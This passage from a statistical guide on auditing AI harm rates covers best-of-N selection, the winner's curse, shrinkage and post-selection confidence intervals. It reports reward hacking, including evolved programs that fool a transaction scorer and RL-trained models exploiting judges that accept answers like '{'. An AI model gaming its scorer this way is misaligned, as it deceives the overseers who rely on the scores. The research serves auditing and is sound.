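The researchers split the final figure into two parts. In 1.6% of cases, every response that passed the filter was unsafe, so there was no safe response to select. In 11.7%, safe responses were available but the reward model scored an unsafe one higher. The first kind of failure became rarer as N grew, because more candidates meant more chances of a safe one, so the increase came from unsafe responses outscoring safe ones.

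They then replaced Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, and kept the same responses, filter decisions and verdicts. The unsafe share fell from 9.1% to 6.8%. The cautious selector had a higher unsafe share, 8.7%, because it relied less on the reward model, which happened to favor safe responses. When they kept Beaver but used a different filter, ShieldGemma, the unsafe share rose from 12.1% to 14.8%.

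The prompts were all adversarial, so these rates do not describe everyday use. But the Skywork result shows that a developer can reverse the effect of selection on harm by changing only the scoring model, so an audit done before such a change may no longer apply.

### Where more selection stops helping

Selection can also improve outputs at first and then make them worse. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) calls the turning point the hacking threshold. Beyond it, a larger N still raises the proxy score but lowers true quality.

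They rank outputs by proxy score, from u = 0 for the lowest to u = 1 for the highest, and write r(u) for the true quality at each rank. Best-of-N gives rank u the weight N·u^(N−1), which shifts toward the top of the ranking as N grows. The threshold is the value of N at which a small increase no longer changes the expected quality:

∫₀¹ r(u) (1 + N ln u) u^(N−1) du = 0.

An auditor can apply this to harm by setting r to 1 for a harmless output and 0 for a harmful one. Expected quality is then the share of returned outputs that are harmless.

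Their main theorem is that expected quality has at most one turning point as N grows. It may rise steadily, fall from the start, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. They call the theorem "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", but it allows quality to improve steadily.

The theorem also needs an unstated assumption, that r(u) itself changes direction at most once. Suppose outputs are bad in the bottom half of the ranking, good from there to the 99th percentile, bad from the 99th to the 99.99th, and good above that. Best-of-N then returns a good output 49% of the time at N = 1, 92% at N = 5, 5.5% at N = 500 and 99% at N = 50,000, so the rate of harm changes direction twice. An auditor who sees harm fall as N rises from 1 to 5 therefore cannot assume that it will keep falling.

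Khalaf and colleagues tested real reward models on 800 prompts with 12,600 responses each, treating a larger reward model's score as true quality. They trained some of the smaller models on clean preference data and others on data with 25% label noise, to imitate disagreement among human raters. In some runs true quality peaked and then declined as N increased, and their algorithm found the best N. In others, selecting by the reward model always lowered true quality, so the best policy was not to select at all.

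The algorithm needs both the proxy score and the true quality of each output in a sample, so an auditor has to collect verdicts from the judge. At N = 1,000, almost all the weight falls on the top 1% of the ranking, and a random sample of 3,000 outputs contains only about 30 from that 1%. Judging a larger share of the top-ranked outputs, and weighting the verdicts to correct for the uneven sampling, would make better use of the judge's time.

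### Exploits in evolutionary search

The formula 1 − (1 − p)^N assumes that the N candidates are independent draws from one distribution. Evolutionary search breaks this assumption because it builds new candidates from the best earlier ones. Once it finds a way to cheat the scorer, it can produce many variants of the same trick.

In *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) found an example in 600 logged runs. The logs cover 40 runs of each of three search methods on each of five programming tasks, with 200 rounds per run. For comparison, the language model used in the searches wrote 8,000 independent programs for each task from the task description alone.

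One task was to schedule 300 database transactions to finish quickly. The winning program from a method called AdaEvolve scheduled only 3 of them, but the scorer accepted the result, so AdaEvolve appeared to beat independent sampling by a factor of 5.06. In the worst run on this task, the top 69 distinct programs all used the same exploit, and more than a third of all candidates had the exploit's score.

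Oved and colleagues re-ran the leading programs, counted only those that placed every transaction, and dropped three runs in which all the stored top programs were exploits. The advantage fell from 5.06 to 1.02 when both sides had the same budget of tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for. For a second method, OpenEvolve, it fell from 1.14 to 1.02.

The third method, EvoX, kept its advantage of 1.04 because all forty of its winning programs placed every transaction. If the runs are independent, forty clean winners show only that fewer than about 7% of EvoX runs end in an exploit. A developer who started forty new runs and kept the best one could still ship an exploit up to 95% of the time. A single clean draw gives the same, nearly worthless assurance.

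An exploit was the winning program in 3 of the 120 transaction-scheduling runs across the three methods, but one of those 3 produced AdaEvolve's headline result. On PRISM, a task about managing a language-model server, 22 of 120 runs ended with a program that answered only 2% of requests. The logs recorded that failure, so a simple check removed these programs before scoring. Two mathematical tasks had scorers that verified the output directly, and the researchers found no exploits in either.

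The choice of language model also mattered. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5 mini and the scorer stayed the same, all 118 transaction-scheduling winners examined placed every transaction.

### Predicting which errors a model will exploit

A weakness in a scorer does damage only if the model produces outputs that exploit it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, used this idea to predict the results of reinforcement learning. They trained a small language model on mathematics problems and used other language models to judge its answers. Such judges sometimes accept an answer consisting only of "{" or "Thought process:".

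For each of 14 such patterns, the researchers measured two rates before training. One was how often the model produced the pattern, and the other was how often the judge wrongly accepted it. They call the product of the two, multiplied by the number of responses per training step, the pattern's exposure:

exposure = N × P(model produces the pattern) × P(judge accepts it).

This is the expected number of rewarded exploits per step. It has the same form as the limit Np, where p is now the share of responses that are both bad and accepted.

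The model almost never produced these patterns by itself. Lyu and colleagues found 19 cases in 174,760 responses, and the model learned no exploitation in three training runs without planted patterns. They therefore planted each pattern in the model's earlier training data, at rates between 0.3% and 4%. The model learned to exploit a pattern in 12 of the 36 main runs, which include the three without planted patterns.

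| Measure taken before training | Runs in which it ranked the first exploited pattern highest |
|---|---|
| Exposure | 12 of 12 |
| Judge's false-acceptance rate alone | 6 of 12 |
| Model's rate of producing the pattern alone | 2 of 12 |

The researchers then made predictions before running new experiments. In six runs they planted only two patterns, chosen so that exposure and one of the simpler measures would give different predictions. Exposure predicted correctly in all six. In one pair of runs, for example, the judge accepted "Thought process:" 86% of the time and "{" 69%, but the model exploited "{" first because it produced "{" several times as often. In four other runs, the researchers blocked one pattern by rule, and exposure predicted the next exploit in three.

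Exploitation occurred only on hard problems. The training method, GRPO, compares each response with others to the same problem. On a hard problem, most honest attempts fail, so a fake answer that the judge accepts receives a large reward. On an easy problem, a fake answer gains little because most other responses also succeed.

The study suggests that auditors check a judge's errors together with the model's habits before training starts. In this case, about 4,000 sampled responses were enough to measure the habits. However, the method covers only patterns that someone has already listed, and the evidence comes from one model with 1.5 billion parameters and mostly planted behavior. The method also predicts only the first exploit. In three of the four runs where exposure and the judge's error rate gave different predictions, the other planted pattern later took over, so an auditor still has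 to examine the finished model.

### Sampling what the system returns

The direct remedy is to draw prompts at random, run the complete selection process on each, and judge only the output it returns. The number of candidates, the filter, the scoring model and any retries must match those in the real system. The rule of three then applies to the returned outputs.

This requires more generation than an ordinary audit of the same size, but no more judging. The table compares three audits of a system that returns the best of 100 outputs.

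| Audit | Outputs generated | Outputs judged | Limit on the harm rate of returned outputs if all are clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 ordinary outputs | 300 | 300 | 63% |
| 30,000 ordinary outputs | 30,000 | 30,000 | 1% |
| 300 returned outputs | 30,000 | 300 | 1% |

Both of the larger audits generate 30,000 outputs and reach the same limit. If 100 candidates are all clean, the winner must be clean too, so finding 30,000 clean ordinary outputs gives the same limit as finding 300 clean winners. But checking only the winners requires 29,700 fewer judgments. If a person needs ten minutes to check a program, that reduces the work from 5,000 hours to 50.

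Sampling winners is also more informative when some outputs are harmful. If 30 of the 30,000 ordinary outputs break the rule, the auditor cannot tell whether selection returned nearly all of them or none. Checking the 300 winners shows how many harmful outputs selection returned.

Generating the programs can still take many tokens. In the experiments by Oved and colleagues, one independently written program used between 4,064 and 6,050 tokens, depending on the task. At that rate, 300 ordinary programs would use about 1.2 to 1.8 million tokens, and 300 best-of-100 winners would use about 120 to 180 million. Evolutionary search used much more. A set of 40 runs used 194 million tokens on average, or about 4.9 million per run, so 300 winners would use about 1.5 billion.

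Some audits don't require these extra generations. When a system is already in use, the auditor can sample returned outputs from its logs without generating new ones. Reinforcement learning builds the selection into the model, so each output requires only one generation, as in an ordinary audit.

An auditor can also use the same candidates to estimate the harm rate at several values of N. Wachi and colleagues reused their 256 responses per prompt for nine values, from 1 to 256. A classifier labeled their responses, but a human judge would not have to read all 256. In plain best-of-N, doubling N changes the winner only half the time, so following one sequence of candidates through all nine values takes about five verdicts per prompt on average.

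If the developer later increases N, the earlier audit still limits the harm rate. The best of 1,000 outputs is the best of ten winners, each chosen from 100. A harm rate below 1% at N = 100 therefore implies a rate below about 2% at N = 200 and below 9.6% at N = 1,000, provided the model, the scoring and the mix of requests stay the same.

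## Why do selected items look safer or more harmful than they are?

When scores vary by chance, selection also makes the chosen item's score misleading. The top-scoring item is usually both good and lucky, and the luck doesn't carry over to the next measurement.

In the simplest case, someone measures three options that are all worth exactly zero, each with a random error from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Each measurement is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so whoever picks that option should expect to be disappointed by that amount. The example comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, who called the effect the optimizer's curse. "Winner's curse" is an older name from auctions for oil leases, where the company that most overestimates the oil tends to win.

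The expected disappointment grows with the number of options. It is about 1.5 standard deviations for ten equal options, 2.0 for 30 and 2.5 for 100. It falls when the options really differ, because the best one is then selected more often, but it falls more slowly than *The Optimizer's Curse* (2006) reported. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, traced the mistake to an error in their simulation. If the true values are one standard deviation apart, the expected disappointment is 0.54 rather than the reported 0.22. If they are two apart, it is 0.21 rather than 0.05. The reported figure of 0.85 for three equal options was correct.

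As Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse*, the naive estimate of the chosen option's value is too optimistic, but that doesn't make the choice a bad one. A company that tests several models equally thoroughly should normally release the one with the lowest measured harm rate, but it shouldn't expect the rate to stay that low.

### The worst prompt and the safest model

Suppose an auditor collects 50 replies to each of 100 prompts, and every prompt has the same true harm rate, 2%. The worst-looking prompt will have four harmful replies, or 8%, in 56% of such audits, and more than four in another 27%. An auditor who reports 8% as that prompt's harm rate overstates it by a factor of four. The usual 95% confidence interval for four out of 50 runs from 2.2% to 19.2%, so it also excludes the true rate.

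At the other end, about 36 of the 100 prompts will show no harmful replies. An auditor who lists these as safe understates their harm rate, which is the same 2%.

Developers meet the second error when they choose a model for its safety. Suppose a company trains 27 models, each with a true harm rate of 2%, and judges 500 replies from each. On average, the lowest measured rate will be 0.87%. Even if the company ran every test honestly, it would advertise less than half the true rate.

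The simplest remedy is to measure the chosen item again. On average, another 50 replies to the worst prompt will contain one harmful reply, and another 500 from the released model will contain ten. The company has already judged 13,500 replies, so judging those 500 adds less than 4% to its work. The new replies must not have been used to choose or tune the model.

### Correcting the estimate by shrinkage

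When a new measurement is impossible or too expensive, the auditor can correct the old one by moving it toward the average of similar items. Statisticians call this shrinkage. It requires a prior, which is a distribution of true values across items. In empirical Bayes methods, the auditor estimates the prior from the measurements themselves or from past audits.

The calculation is easiest when both the true values and the measurement errors follow normal distributions. Let m be the average true value, τ² the variance of the true values, σ² the variance of the measurement error and z the measured value of one item. The corrected estimate is

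estimate = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] × (z − m).

The fraction in brackets is the share of the variation among measurements that reflects real differences. In the audit of 100 prompts, m is 2% and σ is about two percentage points. The prompts all have the same true rate, so τ² is zero and the estimate for every prompt is 2%. If the true rates also had a standard deviation of two points, the fraction would be one half, and a measured rate of 8% would give an estimate of 5%.

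The auditor doesn't know τ² but can estimate it by subtracting σ² from the variance of the measured rates. If the measured rates vary no more than they would by chance, the estimate is zero.

Tweedie's formula does the same job without a normal prior. Efron (2011), in *Tweedie's Formula and Selection Bias*, examined it as a correction for studies with a large number of estimates, where the largest few probably overshoot. It was first reported by Herbert Robbins in 1956. If f(z) is the density of all the measured values, then

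estimate = z + σ² × (slope of ln f at z).

The formula lowers estimates above the peak of the density f, where f slopes downward, and raises estimates below the peak. The more steeply f falls, the more likely it is that an extreme measurement comes from an ordinary item with a large error. If f is normal, the formula reduces to the one above.

Harm counts need a slightly different version, because a prompt can have zero or one harmful replies but nothing in between. For 50 replies per prompt, the ratio of neighboring counts replaces the slope:

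odds of harm after x harmful replies ≈ [(x + 1) / (50 − x)] × (prompts with x + 1) / (prompts with x).

When every prompt has a 2% harm rate, the auditor can expect 36.4 prompts with no harmful replies and 37.2 with one. The estimated odds of harm for a prompt with no harmful replies are therefore (1/50) × (37.2/36.4), or about 0.02, which corresponds to a harm rate of 2%. The auditor recovers the true rate for these prompts without assuming anything about how the rates vary. The formula works badly for the worst prompt because its estimate depends on how many prompts did worse, and since none did, the estimate is zero.

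A beta-binomial model avoids this by fitting a smooth curve to all the counts. It assumes that the true harm rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, a and b. After x harmful replies out of n, the estimate is

(x + a) / (n + a + b).

The prior therefore counts as a + b extra replies, of which a are harmful. With a = 1 and b = 49, it adds 50 replies, one of them harmful. The average harm rate is still 2%, but the prompts now differ in their true harm rates. The table compares this case with the original one.

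| Harmful replies out of 50 | Measured rate | Expected prompts if all have a 2% rate | Corrected rate | Expected prompts if rates vary | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 36.4 | 2% | 49.5 | 1% |
| 1 | 2% | 37.2 | 2% | 25.3 | 2% |
| 2 | 4% | 18.6 | 2% | 12.8 | 3% |
| 3 | 6% | 6.1 | 2% | 6.4 | 4% |
| 4 | 8% | 1.5 | 2% | 3.2 | 5% |
| 5 or more | 10% or more | 0.3 | 2% | 3.0 | 6% or more |

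If the worst of 100 prompts has a measured rate of 8%, the corrected estimate can be 2% or 5%, depending on the results for the other 99. Readers can't make this correction if the auditor publishes only the worst prompt.

Shrinkage can also change which item looks best when some tests are larger than others. Suppose model A produces no harmful replies in 50 and model B produces three in 1,000. A looks safer because its observed rate is 0% and B's is 0.3%. If both models' harm rates follow the same beta prior, with a = 1 and b = 49, the estimates become 1% for A and 0.38% for B, so B looks safer.

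### When shrinkage already accounts for selection

Shrinkage formulas ignore the fact that the auditor picked out the worst prompt. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) shows when this is harmless. The paper studies experiments at Meta, where the company tries out product changes and launches those with good measured results. If each change has its own true effect drawn from the prior, and the launch decision depends only on the measurement, the estimate needs no further correction. The audit example shows why. When rates vary, prompts with four harmful replies have an average true rate of 5%, whether or not the auditor singles one of them out.

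Mudd and colleagues describe a contrasting case in which a company tests one change many times and uses only the tests that passed. The shrinkage formula does not remove the bias in this case because all the tests measure the same true effect. A developer would create the same problem by running five safety tests on one model and submitting only the cleanest result. The auditor would then need to know how many tests the developer ran and how it chose which one to submit.

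### When the prior is wrong

The result about selection also requires a correct prior, which an auditor rarely has. Hayashi (2025) notes that the choice of prior can significantly change the results. The most worrying errors in an audit involve heavy tails, where extreme true values are much more common than the prior allows.

Suppose an auditor uses the beta prior above, which fitted past audits well, and then tests a new jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around a model's safeguards) whose true harm rate is 60%. It produces about 30 harmful replies out of 50, so the raw estimate is accurate. Shrinkage lowers the estimate to (30 + 1)/(50 + 50), or 31%, about half the true rate.

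Mudd and colleagues found the same thing in simulations. Shrinkage with a correct normal prior removed the selection bias, and no other method did better. When the true effects had very heavy tails, the shrunken estimates were worse than the raw ones. Shrinkage also overcorrected when the prior assumed an average effect of zero but the true average was well above zero.

One alternative to ordinary shrinkage adjusts the prior variance separately for each item. An extreme measurement widens the prior for that item, so the correction fades as the measurement becomes more extreme. For example, suppose the prior has mean 0, and both its variance and the error variance are 1. Ordinary shrinkage turns a measured 2 into 1.0 and a measured 10 into 5.0. The adjusted method gives 1.1 and 9.6. It shrinks real outliers less, but it also undercorrects some items whose measurements were extreme by luck.

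Mudd and colleagues tested both methods on 167 experiments that Meta had repeated with new samples. Compared with the raw estimates, ordinary shrinkage reduced the average error in predicting the repeat result by 12%, and the adjusted method by 21%. Even a perfect estimate would have had some error, because the repeat results also contain random error. For a prompt that looks catastrophic, sampling 50 more replies is usually better than applying either formula.

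### How much luck is in a leading score?

The leader on a public leaderboard is the entry with the best of many measured scores. In *SOTA or Luck?* ("SOTA" means "state of the art"), Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimated how much of the leaders' scores was luck. They used a bootstrap, which imitates chance variation by repeatedly resampling the data already collected.

Their procedure starts from a table showing how every model did on each of the benchmark's N tasks. A computer draws m of these tasks at random, with replacement, and ranks the models again. It then compares the new winner's score on the drawn tasks with the same model's score on all N. The difference is an estimate of how much selection flatters a winner. The computer repeats this thousands of times and calculates

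adjustment = √(m/N) × average of (winner's score on the m tasks − same model's score on all N tasks).

The square root is there because smaller samples are noisier, so a winner on m tasks benefits from more luck than a winner on N. An ordinary bootstrap would draw N tasks, as many as the benchmark has. But the gaps between closely matched models are partly luck, and a full-size resample treats them as real. Smaller resamples are noisy enough to reorder nearly tied models. Xu and colleagues set m at N^0.9, which is 268 for a benchmark of 500 tasks.

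A February 2026 snapshot of SWE-bench Verified, the software repair test, had 173 entries, two of which shared the lead at 79.2%. The method lowers both scores to 78.3%, an adjustment of 0.90 percentage points averaged over the two tied positions. The top score had risen 13 times during 2025, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.90 points.

Across 14 benchmarks, the adjustment for the leader ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point in seven. The table gives five examples. The last column shows how many entries the test could not clearly separate from the leader.

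| Benchmark | Tasks | Entries | Adjustment for the leader (points) | Entries in the leading group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 3.86 | 19 |
| Tau2-Bench, airline service | 50 | 7 | 3.07 | 5 |
| Tau2-Bench, telecom service | 114 | 7 | 0.18 | 1 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 173 | 0.90 | 13 |
| WildBench | 988 | 63 | 0.09 | 2 |

Small benchmarks tend to need large adjustments, but the telecom benchmark is an exception because its leader was well ahead. Among closely matched models, halving the expected inflation takes about four times as many tasks.

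To check the method, Xu and colleagues randomly split each benchmark's tasks in half 200 times. They chose a winner and calculated its adjustment on one half, then scored the same model on the other. The adjustment reduced the average error in the winner's score from 2.38 points to 0.73. These errors are larger than those on a full benchmark because each half has fewer tasks. The remaining error was 0.18 points for SWE-bench Verified but 3.22 for LiveBench's instruction-following test, where each half had only 25 tasks.

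They also created 100 artificial benchmarks, modeled on SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true score.

| Method | Average overstatement of the winner (points) | Typical size of the error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Beta-binomial shrinkage | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Ordinary bootstrap | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Bootstrap with fewer tasks | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Repeated sample splitting | 0.06 | 1.64 |

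Shrinkage removed only 22% of the bias, probably because the prior covered all 173 entries, from very weak to very strong. Against such a wide spread, a score of 79% isn't unusual, so the formula barely changes it. The leader's score is inflated by luck because it is the highest among a dozen near-equals, and a single beta curve doesn't describe that cluster. Removing the bias makes winners' scores right on average, but any one of them can still be well off, since the root mean square error (last column) stays above 1.5 points for every method.

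The bootstrap can also overcorrect. In a simulation of two models with true scores of 50% and 60%, selection inflated the winner's score by less than 0.01 points, but the bootstrap adjusted it by an average of 0.18 points.

An auditor could use the same method to correct the harm rate of the safest of 27 models. The auditor would repeatedly resample the prompts, find the model with the lowest harm rate in each resample, and measure how far that rate fell below that model's rate on the full set of prompts. This requires the verdicts on every prompt for all 27 models, so an auditor can't use the method if the developer discloses only the safest model's results.

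### Errors that a new measurement repeats

Xu and colleagues treat the models' answers and the judges' verdicts as fixed, so their adjustment accounts only for chance in which tasks were chosen. If a judge wrongly favors one model's style, the resampled scores contain the same bias.

Every measured harm rate combines the true rate, a random error that changes from one measurement to the next and a systematic error that stays the same. Selection favors items for which any of these is large. Suppose all three are independent and normally distributed with equal variances. An item that measures nine points above average will then have, on average, three points of extra true harm, three of systematic error and three of random error. A new measurement removes only the random error. Shrinkage based on the random error also leaves the systematic error, because it treats every difference that persists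 as real.

A repeat test can therefore fail when the judge is biased. Suppose three of the 100 prompts with a true harm rate of 2% are about computer security, and on those three the judge also flags 10% of harmless replies because of their vocabulary. The worst-looking prompt will almost certainly be one of the three, with a flag rate of about 16%. Retesting it with 50 new replies lowers the rate to about 12% on average, and thousands more replies would not bring it closer to the true 2%.

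Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026), in *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, show how large such errors can become when an optimizer looks for them. They study decisions based on a predictive model, such as which treatment to give each patient. Nobody observes what would have happened under the other treatments, so researchers often use a model's predictions to estimate how well the chosen decisions will work. The expected estimate is then

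expected estimate = true value + average prediction error on the chosen decisions.

If the prediction errors are purely random, researchers can eliminate the last term by evaluating with a second model fitted to separate data. The term remains if both models make the same mistake.

Bastani and colleagues prove with an example that a selected item can look better than it is even when there is no random error. In the example, a drug's benefit rises steadily until 99% of the maximum dose and then drops to zero at the full dose. A researcher with unlimited data fits a straight line, which is accurate almost everywhere, with a root mean square error below 6% of the greatest possible benefit. Because the line keeps rising, the researcher picks the full dose and predicts 99.5% of the greatest benefit, but the patient gets none. Fitting another straight line to new data would give the same prediction.

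Researchers simulated a program that assigns refugees to 43 locations to increase employment. Some locations had better job prospects than others. But each had a fixed number of places, and no refugee was better suited to one location than another, so no assignment could raise the expected employment rate. The researchers trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and used them to assign 1,000 more. The models' predictions still showed gains of around 60%, within the range of 22% to 75% in published studies of real refugees. For two of the three kinds of model, refitting to resampled data left much of the false gain in place.

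The simulation shows that this way of evaluating the published programs can report a large gain when there is none, but it doesn't show that the programs fail. An unbiased alternative uses only the refugees who happened to be sent where the program would have sent them, and weights them by how likely that was. With 43 locations, few refugees qualify, so the estimates are very noisy. The flawed method is common in at least one field. Bastani and colleagues found 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from decisions optimized in this way, and 53 of them used a model's predictions to evaluate the result.

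An auditor takes the same risk by using one automated judge both to find the worst or safest items and to measure them. A second judge helps only if it makes different mistakes, which is doubtful when both were trained on similar data. As with safety hacking, a low average error does not remove the risk.

Human review can separate the two kinds of error, but which replies people should read depends on the direction of selection. For the security prompt, the judge would flag about six of 50 new replies. A person who read those six would typically find one harmful reply, which gives the correct rate of 2%. For a model that a company chose for its low harm rate, people should instead read replies that the judge passed. If the judge misses half of that model's harmful replies, a true harm rate of 2% will appear as 1% in every test, and a person would have to read about 100 passed replies to find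 each harmful one.

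## How can a confidence interval stay valid after selection?

Shrinkage gives an auditor a better estimate for a chosen item, but a safety claim usually also needs a range, or at least an upper limit. The standard 95% confidence interval assumes that someone chose what to measure before seeing the results. When that choice depends on the results, the interval can contain the true value far less than 95% of the time. Post-selection inference is a family of methods for building intervals that keep their stated coverage after this kind of selection.

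Suppose an auditor gives safety scores to m equally safe systems, and each score has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The usual interval runs from 1.96 below a score to 1.96 above it. Around the highest score, it misses whenever the largest of the m errors is above 1.96 or below −1.96, so its coverage is

0.975^m − 0.025^m.

With two systems this is still 95%. It falls to 78% with ten systems and to 28% with 50.

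In *Inference conditional on selection*, Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026) computed ordinary 90% confidence intervals for the winners of 2,000 simulated contests. When the candidates were all equally good, fewer than 1% of the intervals contained the winner's true value. That share was 78% when the candidates differed moderately and 89% when they differed a lot. The ordinary interval needs almost no correction when one candidate is far ahead.

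### Coverage on average and for a named system

Statisticians disagree about what a corrected interval should promise. Average coverage means that

P(the interval contains the chosen item's true value) ≥ 95%,

where the probability runs over every item that might have won. Conditional coverage means that

P(the interval contains item k's true value, given that item k won) ≥ 95%, for every k.

Conditional coverage implies average coverage, because the average is a weighted mean of the conditional figures, but the reverse isn't true. In another simulation, Neufeld and colleagues gave one candidate a true value of 4 and all the others 0, with a standard error of 1. Using a method that guarantees only average coverage, at the 90% level, they got intervals that contained the winner's true value 98.3% of the time overall. Coverage was 100% when the best candidate won but only 81.1% when another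 one did, which happened in about 9% of the contests. Ordinary intervals had coverage of 85.2% overall and 0% when the wrong candidate won.

An auditor who reports that system B has a harm rate below 1%, and reports it only because B won, needs conditional coverage. A regulator who reviews hundreds of winners and wants 95% of the published limits to be right can settle for average coverage. But the errors may then be concentrated among mediocre systems that won by luck, and those are the approvals a regulator should worry about most.

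Neufeld and colleagues favor conditional coverage for much the same reason. They concede that requiring it can make the interval so wide that it is almost uninformative, in which case average coverage may be the realistic goal.

### The safest of 50 systems

Suppose an auditor runs 500 tests on each of 50 systems, and the system chosen for release has no failures. If the auditor had picked that system before testing, the rule of three would give an upper limit of 0.60% on its harm rate.

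After selection, that limit is far too optimistic. If all 50 systems have a true harm rate of 0.6%, each has a 5% chance of passing all 500 tests, and at least one will do so in 92% of audits. The auditor would then report a limit just below the true rate. Even if every true rate is 1%, at least one system will pass all 500 tests in 28% of audits.

The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of candidates. The auditor builds a limit for every system with an error of 0.05/50 = 0.001 instead of 0.05, and reports the one for the chosen system. The chance that any of the 50 limits is wrong is at most 50 × 0.001 = 5%, so the chosen system's limit is wrong at most 5% of the time, however anyone chose it. For a clean result, the equation behind the rule of three becomes

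(1 − p)^500 = 0.001, so p = 1.37%.

For m systems and n clean tests, this limit is roughly ln(m/0.05)/n. The rule of three, 3/n, becomes about 7/n for 50 systems and 10/n for 1,000. The limit grows slowly with m, but the auditor must know m. A developer who tested 50 systems but reports only five will get a limit of 0.9% instead of 1.4%.

Bonferroni works even if the systems' errors are related, as they may be when every system answers the same prompts. It also works if the company chose for reasons it never wrote down. But a hopeless candidate widens the interval as much as a close rival does, and the method guarantees coverage only on average. The 98.3% and 81.1% in the simulation above are Bonferroni results.

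The remaining option is to test the chosen system again. If it passes 500 fresh tests, the upper limit is 0.60%, with no correction for selection, because the choice came before the new data. This limit also has conditional coverage, so it supports a claim about the named system. To reach 0.60% with Bonferroni, the auditor would need about 1,150 tests of the winner without a failure. Giving every system that many tests would take about 33,000 extra tests, compared with 500 for retesting only the chosen system.

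The auditor shouldn't pool the old results with the new ones and use the ordinary formula, because half of the pooled data helped to pick the winner. Applying Bonferroni to all 1,000 clean tests is valid, but it gives an upper bound of 0.69%, which is looser than the bound from the 500 fresh tests alone. A retest is also valid for only one system, because if a company keeps submitting its next-best system after each failed retest, the retests become a selection too.

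### Splitting the existing data

An auditor who can't run new tests can sometimes use data splitting, which chooses the winner on one part of the existing results and builds its interval from the other part. For the 50 systems, the auditor could choose on 250 tests and measure on the other 250. If the winner passes all of the second 250 tests, the upper limit is 1.19%, slightly lower than Bonferroni's 1.37%. The interval also has conditional coverage.

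The choice must depend on the first half only. If the company has already chosen a system using all 500 tests, analyzing the second half alone does not correct for the selection. The auditor has to choose again from the first half, and may arrive at a different system. The main objection to splitting is that a choice based on half the data is more likely to be wrong. The two halves must also be independent, so reworded versions of one prompt should stay in the same half.

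An auditor who has only a total for each system, such as three failures in 500, can still split the data by shuffling a list of three failures and 497 passes and cutting it in half. This is an example of data thinning, which divides a single measurement into two independent parts.

Thinning adds random noise W to each system's normally distributed score X, where X and W both have a standard error of 1. The auditor chooses the system with the highest X + W and builds the interval around that system's X − W. The two quantities are independent, so the interval stays valid after selection, but X − W has twice the variance of X, which makes the interval √2 times as wide as an ordinary one. *Inference after selection on randomized p-values* (Perry and Witten, 2026) compares several methods and finds that thinning widens the interval by this 41% even when the winner is so far ahead that it needs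 no correction.

Data carving recovers some of that loss. Like splitting, it uses part of the data for selection, but it builds the interval from all of the data, after adjusting for the selection. Neufeld and colleagues note that carving gives more precise results than splitting, but that the calculation can be hard and software is scarce.

### Conditional intervals

A conditional method uses all the data both to select the winner and to compute its interval, and it bases the interval on how the winner's score is distributed given that it won. For example, suppose a developer publishes a result only if it reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, p ≤ 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least as striking if there were no real effect. Without an effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, so a published p is equally likely to fall anywhere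 between 0 and 0.05. To keep the false positive rate at 5% among published results with no real effect, a reader should accept only results with p below 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025. Perry and Witten describe this test, which doesn't require access to the unpublished results.

For the highest of several scores, the threshold is the runner-up's score. Let x be the winner's score, r the runner-up's and μ the winner's unknown true value, with a standard error of 1. Because the winner had to beat r, its score follows a truncated normal distribution, which is a normal curve with everything below r cut off. The probability of a winning score no higher than x is

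[Φ(x − μ) − Φ(r − μ)] / [1 − Φ(r − μ)],

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below t. The 95% conditional interval contains every value of μ for which this fraction lies between 0.025 and 0.975. The method assumes normal errors of known size, and the auditor must be able to state the selection rule exactly. A choice that someone made by browsing through the results doesn't qualify.

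The width depends on how far the winner is ahead. An ordinary interval runs from 2.0 below the score to 2.0 above it.

| Winner's lead over the runner-up, in standard errors | Lower end of the conditional interval | Upper end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2.0 below the winner's score | 2.0 above |
| 2 | 2.4 below | 2.0 above |
| 1 | 3.9 below | 1.9 above |
| 0.5 | 7.5 below | 1.8 above |
| 0.1 | 36.9 below | 1.0 above |

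A system whose true value is far below r will almost never beat r, but when it does, it usually wins by very little. A narrow win is therefore what we would expect from a very bad system that won by luck. The method can't rule out this explanation, because its probabilities are calculated only among cases in which the system won, and so don't reflect how unlikely the win was. Neufeld and colleagues cite a proof that the average width of these intervals is infinite.

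The same problem arises with the 50 systems, using failure counts instead of scores. Suppose ties go to whichever system the auditor tested first, and the chosen system was tested before all the others. If the best of the other 49 had r failures, the chosen system must have had r or fewer. Its count therefore follows a binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of failures in a fixed number of independent tests) with values above r excluded.

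| Fewest failures among the other 49 systems | Conditional upper limit for the clean winner |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.62% |
| 2 | 1.04% |
| 1 | 3.7% |
| 0 | No limit below 100% |

In the last row, the system could be chosen only if it had a clean record, so the record adds no information once we know the system was chosen. Ties like this are normal among safe systems. If all 50 had a harm rate of 0.2%, about 18 would pass all 500 tests.

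### Hybrid intervals

*Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) proposes a compromise for close contests, called a hybrid interval. The method starts with a 99.5% simultaneous interval, meaning one from a set that covers every candidate at once, as Bonferroni's does. It then repeats the conditional calculation, assuming the true value lies inside that interval, and adjusts the error rate for the 0.5% of cases in which it doesn't.

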